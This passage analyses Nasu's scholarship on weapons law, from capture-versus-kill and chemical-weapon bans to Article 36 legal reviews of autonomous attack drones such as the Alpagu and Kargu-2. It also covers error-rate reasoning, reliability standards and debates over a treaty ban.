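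Nasu tested the distinction on a dispute about whether soldiers must capture an enemy whom they could lawfully kill. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC stated that forces should cause no more death or injury than they actually need to. It gave the example of a target sitting in a restaurant in an area that the attacker firmly controls. Ryan Goodman, a law professor, drew on the rule against unnecessary suffering to support a similar restraint. Hays Parks, an American expert on the law of war, objected that no treaty provision or state practice supported the ICRC's position. Michael Schmitt, replying to Goodman, argued that each rule already balances necessity and humanity, so neither principle can serve as an additional rule.

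Nasu sided with Parks and Schmitt. He added that the target might walk into a crowd while a capture team was on its way, and that the raid could then kill civilians whom an immediate drone strike would have spared. That depends heavily on the facts, since a missile fired at a restaurant also endangers the other diners. Still, if he is right about the law, a weapons reviewer need not insist on the least harmful weapon available. The reviewer protects fighters by applying Article 35(2) and the bans on specific weapons. Nasu thought the ICRC's position might anticipate future law on humane ways of attacking a lawful target.

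Incapacitating chemicals produce the opposite conflict, because the banned weapon might be less harmful to the fighter than a lawful one. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them in war but makes an exception for law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an opiate into a Moscow theatre to free hostages from Chechen separatists. Nasu imagined a tiny drone that injects one enemy fighter with a drug that wears off. The convention would prohibit this, but the same drone could lawfully detonate an explosive just above the fighter's head.

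Nasu argued that states had banned chemical weapons mainly because these weapons endanger civilians indiscriminately. If that were the states' only concern, he argued, there would be no sound legal reason to apply the ban to a drug delivered to one lawful target. But the 1899 ban on asphyxiating gas had a different basis. The American delegate, Captain Mahan, asked why gas was crueller than drowning a ship's crew with a torpedo. His Russian counterpart replied that some sailors survive a torpedo, but gas would kill them all.

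The US record in Vietnam is a reason to doubt Nasu's hypothetical. American troops used the tear gas CS to clear tunnels and bunkers of unknown size. On the narrowest estimates Longuet cites, a lethal dose of CS is 2,500 times the incapacitating dose, but by one calculation a single grenade could produce a lethal dose in a ten-cubic-metre shelter in under two minutes. A doctor in Vietnam treated some twenty to thirty people exposed to high concentrations, and half of them died. Longuet also fears that using tear gas in battle could provoke the use of deadlier chemicals. A drug injected by drone would avoid the problem of enclosed air, but soldiers in combat would still have to get the dose right for a stranger.

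### Applying a ban that no longer fits

Nasu expected debate to move from how much risk to civilians is acceptable to which ways of disabling a fighter are acceptable. He left the outcome to states and public opinion, and did not conclude that states should repeal the bans. He also doubted that humanitarian concern alone would decide the outcome. Following Boothby, he noted that states sometimes negotiate a ban because they fear a weapon they cannot counter. He also observed that nanotechnology was spreading to countries such as India, Iran and Thailand.

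A reviewer whose state has accepted a ban must apply it, even if the weapon would satisfy the general principles. For example, a reviewer in a country bound by the 1899 declaration has to reject expanding pistol rounds for combat, but could approve them for police work. The United States voted against the declaration and disputes that the ban is customary law, so its reviewers can instead ask whether the wound is excessive. In 2015 the Defense Department began a competition for a new pistol able to fire expanding rounds.

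There are good reasons to limit the reviewer's discretion. A ban based on design gives a clear answer early, often from the drawings, before anyone has evidence about wounds. It is also harder for a government that wants the weapon to argue around. Nasu and Faunce had themselves warned in 2010 that military necessity "easily slips into a justification for derogating from the rule", and cited Britain's defence of the dum-dum. In another example, from the Vietnam War, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara maintained that US forces used the same gases as police at a time when, Longuet reports, soldiers had instructions not to use one of them where "deaths were not acceptable".

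Another reason is reciprocity. In *The Paradox of Nonlethal Weapons*, Allhoff notes that states may give up a weapon because they want their opponents to do the same. An enemy can more easily trust a complete ban than one with exceptions. Nasu cited the 1997 mine-ban convention as a treaty whose scope did not follow from legal principle, because negotiators rejected a US proposal to exempt mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. But under that exemption, other states would have had to judge whether the mechanisms worked. The ICRC has since warned that reversals on mines and cluster munitions risk "making holes in treaties that have saved countless lives".

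These arguments justify obeying a badly drawn ban more than they justify how states drew it. Nasu's criticism is most useful to those who negotiate and amend treaties. The St Petersburg Declaration left room for amendment, but its 400-gram limit weakened because armies fielded lighter explosive rounds and few governments objected. Article 36 makes such change through practice harder, because a conscientious reviewer would stop the first prohibited weapon before a new practice could begin.

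## From 2021: reviewing AI-enabled and autonomous weapons

In 2015 Nasu predicted that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, would not be able to comply with targeting law for decades. He cited Backstrom and Henderson's *New capabilities in warfare* (2013), a survey of the legal and engineering problems in reviewing new weapons. He also doubted that commanders would want a weapon that could learn to act beyond its programmed limits, because they need weapons to operate exactly as they direct. By 2021, armed forces had reportedly used drones that could pick out people to attack, and Nasu began to assess individual models in short essays.

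### Reviewing the Alpagu

In June 2021 the Turkish company STM was reported to have tested the Alpagu, a fixed-wing drone weighing less than two kilograms. The Alpagu is a loitering munition, which waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Its software searches camera images for targets that meet preset criteria. The next month, in *The Alpagu Autonomous Attack Drone*, Nasu worked through the questions an Article 36 review of the weapon would raise.

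He wrote that Turkey and any other state developing or buying the drone had a duty to review it. He cited only Article 36 as the legal basis, but Turkey is not a party to the Protocol. A Turkish duty would have to come from customary law, where its existence is disputed, or from the Geneva Conventions.

Nasu assessed the Alpagu against the two general rules that bind every state, the bans on indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause superfluous injury. He applied the first by asking whether the software could recognise lawful targets, and he distinguished systematic errors from random ones. Systematic errors come from the weapon's design or from how it interacts with its surroundings. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of men in summer uniform might misread civilians in heavy coats every winter. Developers should correct such errors during development and manufacturing,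 though a force can also compensate by restricting where and when it uses the drone. Random errors follow no pattern and are harder to control.

Nasu drew his next point from Backstrom and Henderson's work. The legal test has traditionally depended on what the attacker believed about the target. A machine has no beliefs, so the standard has to become a measurable probability that the target is lawful, and somebody must decide how high that probability has to be before the drone attacks. A lower threshold lets fewer fighters escape but puts more civilians at risk. Nasu found no agreement on what margin of error is legally acceptable, and he warned that field tests alone do not produce good enough data.

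### What an error rate leaves out

The following figures are an illustration and do not describe the Alpagu. Suppose a classifier flags 95 per cent of the fighters it sees and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. The share of civilians among the people it flags is:

(0.05 × civilians) ÷ (0.05 × civilians + 0.95 × fighters)

| Place | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
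|---|---|---|---|
| Town: 100 fighters, 900 civilians | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| Outpost: 100 fighters, 10 civilians | 95 | 0.5 on average | about 0.5% |

The software is the same in both places, but to do as well in the town as at the outpost, it would have to flag only one civilian in 1,800 instead of one in 20.

A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a laboratory error rate whether the weapon is indiscriminate, and the rate may change in the field. A loitering drone may also check the same person many times. If it wrongly flagged civilians in 5 per cent of checks on average in testing, and its errors were random and independent, ten checks would give it a 40 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a given civilian at least once. The same average could also come from systematic errors, in which case the drone might flag the same civilians every time and never flag the others.

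Nasu concluded that whether the Alpagu is indiscriminate "may well be situation-dependent", and he suggested two ways to make its use lawful. A force could confine the drone to a particular battlefield environment, which in the illustration reduces the number of civilians it encounters. Or it could programme the drone to attack only some of the targets the law allows, such as people who are firing weapons, which should reduce the 5 per cent.

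A month earlier, he had relied heavily on the first method in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), an essay for the Lieber Institute. The Kargu-2, a four-rotor drone from the same company, can also select human targets. Nasu argued that commanders could avoid almost all of the problem of telling fighters from civilians by using it only where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to keep civilians away. This is sound up to a point, but it makes the weapon's legality depend on intelligence about who is there. If the outpost in the illustration turned out to shelter 100 civilians instead of 10, their share of the people flagged would rise to 5 per cent.

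### Wounded and surrendering fighters

Keeping civilians out of the area does not protect fighters who are hors de combat, since people are wounded and surrender wherever there is fighting. A UN panel had reported that forces in Libya may have used the Kargu-2 drone against retreating troops. Nasu thought image processing might fail to recognise someone who was unconscious or had internal injuries. A machine could detect that a fighter had dropped a weapon, but some wounded fighters cannot let go of theirs. He wrote that using such a drone while knowing it could not spare these people might amount to an order to give no quarter, which customary law forbids.

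In September 2021 he returned to the subject of surrender in another Lieber Institute post, *LAWS Debate at the United Nations*. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) If a drone spares anyone who drops a rifle, fighters can drop their rifles, wait for it to leave and start fighting again. The law forbids perfidy, which includes faking surrender to kill or injure an enemy. But the offence requires harm to a person or, for parties to the Protocol, capture, so tricking a machine is generally lawful. Nasu proposed a universally recognised surrender procedure that machines could detect, combined with some means of taking the person out of action.

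Until states agree on one, this is a more serious obstacle to approving an anti-personnel drone than the Alpagu essay suggests. Nasu wrote there that limits on the drone's use could avoid the problems of recognising both civilians and people hors de combat. Limiting the area of use does little to solve the second problem. Limiting targets to people who are shooting helps more, because someone who is still shooting has not surrendered, though the drone must also be able to break off its attack if the shooting stops.

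### The explosive charge

Nasu thought the Alpagu's effects were unlikely to be indiscriminate, because its charge explodes close to the target and affects only a small area. He found no clear criteria for superfluous injury, so he used existing bans on particular weapons as a baseline. The closest was the 1868 ban on explosive projectiles under 400 grams. A very light aircraft that carries a small charge to one person comes closer to what that ban covers than earlier guided weapons do.

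He distinguished the Alpagu by its weight and its fuse, which appears to set off the charge near the person rather than on impact. The 1868 declaration covers only projectiles below a certain weight, so a drone of nearly two kilograms falls outside it if the whole drone counts as the projectile, while a 300-gram successor would be covered. The customary rule concerns explosion inside the body, so the fuse matters regardless of the drone's weight.

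Nasu concluded that the Alpagu "may still be assessed as lawful for reasons of legal technicality". A paragraph later he dropped the qualification and wrote that it is not unlawful. The first version fits his evidence better, since he did not know what ammunition the test had used and had not settled what margin of error was acceptable.

The technicality also deals only with the specific ban. A reviewer must still apply the general rule against superfluous injury, and Nasu acknowledged that some might call the drone inhumane because its accuracy leaves the target no chance of survival. He did not work out whether that objection has legal force. A defender could answer that a skilled sniper is just as deadly, yet reviewers do not reject rifles for that reason. Nasu instead used the drone to illustrate his weapons law paradox, in that it would be illegal if it released a chemical that disabled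 people temporarily.

### Targeting rules inside the review

In 2012 Nasu distinguished the review of a weapon from the rules on particular attacks. Yet in his review of the Alpagu, he asks whether the drone can tell civilians from fighters and hold its fire when someone surrenders, which are decisions a soldier with a rifle makes during the attack.

The two positions are compatible, although a review now has to cover more. The 2012 passage was about the test for superfluous injury. Under the rule on indiscriminate weapons, reviewers have always had to ask whether a force can aim a weapon at a lawful target. With a rifle, a reviewer can answer that by testing the barrel and sights. The Alpagu's software selects the person to attack, so a reviewer has to test how well the software distinguishes people before concluding that anyone can aim the weapon lawfully.

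*Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022), Nasu's post for the Lieber Institute, keeps the two bodies of law under separate headings. The Hunter 2-S, made by the Emirati company Halcon, is a group of drones that attack vehicles and aircraft. According to the reports he used, a human operator selects the target, and the drones identify it and jointly determine how many of them dive at it. Under weapons law, Nasu thought the system was unlikely to be indiscriminate if it worked with "a sufficient degree of accuracy and reliability". He held that the rule on unnecessary suffering did not apply, because the drones are meant to destroy objects.

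Most of the post is about targeting law. Nasu argued that the drones need not understand legal rules as long as commanders ensure that they operate within them. He considered two ways a swarm might hit a civilian object. If analysts supply the wrong coordinates and the drones correctly track the object described to them, the attack is not necessarily indiscriminate. An attack is indiscriminate if a commander uses image recognition despite knowing that it carries an intolerable risk of misidentification.

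A commander can hardly know that risk without test results, which the state should have obtained during the review. The review also matters for what Nasu calls "shift cold", redirecting a munition away from its target after release. He thought that a weapon without this ability is not necessarily unlawful, but that commanders may have to consider shifting cold where it is technically possible. They can do so only if the designers have built in the ability. A reviewer who leaves the whole subject to targeting law may not discover that it is missing until after the state has bought the drones.

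### How reliable is reliable enough?

In the September 2021 post, Nasu opposed holding autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than other weapons. Canada had argued for a high degree of reliability and predictability. Nasu called this a double standard and cited Finland's warning that it could encourage armies to keep older, less precise weapons. He added that soldiers also act on limited information and that modern forces often attack targets they cannot see.

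But in the same post he argued that the legal standard of a soldier's reasonable belief cannot be applied to a machine, because soldiers and machines identify targets in such different ways. That makes the charge of a double standard hard to prove. Showing that one standard is stricter requires measuring both on the same scale, and Nasu gave no figures for how often soldiers misidentify people. He called for research to establish what accuracy is sufficient. Until that is settled, a reviewer may have a good estimate of a weapon's error rate but no agreed way to decide whether the weapon passes.

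By 2023 he had moved somewhat towards a stricter standard. His Lieber Institute post *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration* (2023) discussed a US-led political declaration on military AI. The declaration, which 46 states had endorsed, asks states to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nasu treated legal review as an integral part of responsible use and wrote that self-learning systems need more rigorous testing and safeguards.

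Nasu thought states could plausibly argue that a lethal system must stay highly reliable at all times, so that even a slight loss of its ability to distinguish targets should trigger a safeguard. He contrasted this with Nova 2, a small drone that maps the inside of buildings, in which much greater degradation would be tolerable if it only meant bumping into obstacles. He did not fully adopt the stricter standard, which is close to the Canadian position he had criticised.

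Deciding what should trigger the safeguard is also hard. A timer may run out too late, after performance has declined, or too early, while the weapon is still useful. A drone that shuts down when it loses contact with its operator gives up one of the main advantages of autonomy. Nasu expected developers to need measurable definitions of failure and a set response to each type of failure.

He was working on a similar problem with Christopher Korpela, an army colonel and robotics researcher. In *Artificial Intelligence on the Modern Battlefield* (2023), an episode of the Inside West Point podcast, they described a project to turn legal and policy limits into technical parameters for autonomous systems, much as rules of engagement do for soldiers. West Point's dean objected that soldiers themselves find it very hard to tell civilians from people taking part in the fighting. Korpela replied by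 describing a machine working beside a soldier at a checkpoint, perhaps without permission to use lethal force. That could be a good use of the technology, but it does not answer the objection for a drone like the Alpagu, which attacks by exploding.

### Whether national reviews are enough

The ICRC recommended in May 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended legally binding limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use. Nasu proposed some of the same restrictions for the Kargu-2 and the Alpagu, but he would leave each state to impose them under existing law, while the ICRC would put them in a treaty. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would make an anti-personnel Alpagu illegal however well its software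 performed.

The campaign group Article 36 also considers national reviews insufficient and favours negotiations on new rules. The poor record of compliance and the lack of international supervision support its case. Two reviewers could accept very different error rates for the same drone, and neither would have to explain why.

Nasu responded to such proposals in the Kargu-2 essay by arguing that weapons treaties work only when states share a political interest and expect the weapon to do them more harm than good. He argued that states cannot judge this while a technology's potential is unclear, and he expected regulation driven by fear of the unknown to fail quickly. In September 2021 he called a new treaty premature and unnecessary until research had settled the technical standards.

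He and Korpela went further in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*, which opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch had doubted that fully autonomous weapons could meet the rules on distinction and proportionality. Nasu and Korpela answered that this was a technological problem needing a technological solution, and that the law already prohibits an autonomous weapon that behaves unpredictably or performs unreliably. They expected a ban to bind mainly law-abiding states, while states investing heavily in the technology would not join. They argued that a ban could also lead to more civilian deaths, because drones that strike at close range need less explosive and could call off an attack when their sensors detect civilians.

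The argument about who would join a ban is serious. The argument from existing law is weaker, because a prohibition on unreliable weapons has little effect unless somebody tests them and decides what counts as unreliable. Nasu himself had found no settled standard for unreliability. States don't need one to agree on a treaty, however. For instance, they could confine these drones to areas without civilians without agreeing on an error rate.

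In 2019, the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed eleven guiding principles, one of which restates the duty to review new weapons. Reuters (2026) reported in March that states had until the group's mandate ended in September to agree on a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations on prohibitions and regulations.

### Opaque systems and the commander

Nasu has consistently denied that autonomous weapons leave nobody accountable. In the Kargu-2 essay he wrote that commanders always answer for the weapons they employ. He also wrote that they can meet their obligations by limiting the conditions in which a drone operates without supervision, which assumes that they know which limits the drone needs.

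Buchan points out that many modern AI systems are "black boxes", meaning that their developers cannot always explain why they act as they do. A reviewer can record that such a system performed well in a test without knowing which features of the images it relied on, and so cannot tell whether it will perform well elsewhere. Buchan accepts that reviewers can be lawyers, but says they must understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean, which in practice requires working closely with engineers. He allows that a commander with a legal adviser may sometimes carry out a review in the field, but for complex AI they may lack the technical knowledge and have no expert to ask.

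He therefore describes the review as a two-sided, or "dyadic", process that can help commanders understand how to use a complex weapon lawfully. Backstrom and Henderson had already urged lawyers to learn how forces would use a weapon and to help write practical guidelines for it. Nasu reached a similar view in 2023, when he dismissed "meaningful human control" as hollow and preferred "systems of control". This approach, which Australia had proposed in 2019, relies on the procedures that armed forces apply throughout a weapon's life, from design and testing to use.

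For a drone like the one in the illustration, the reviewer would have to give the commander the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test conditions (terrain, weather and clothing) and the kinds of civilian the software most often mistakes for fighters, as well as an approval. The commander could then add a current estimate of how many civilians are in the area, which no reviewer could have supplied in advance.
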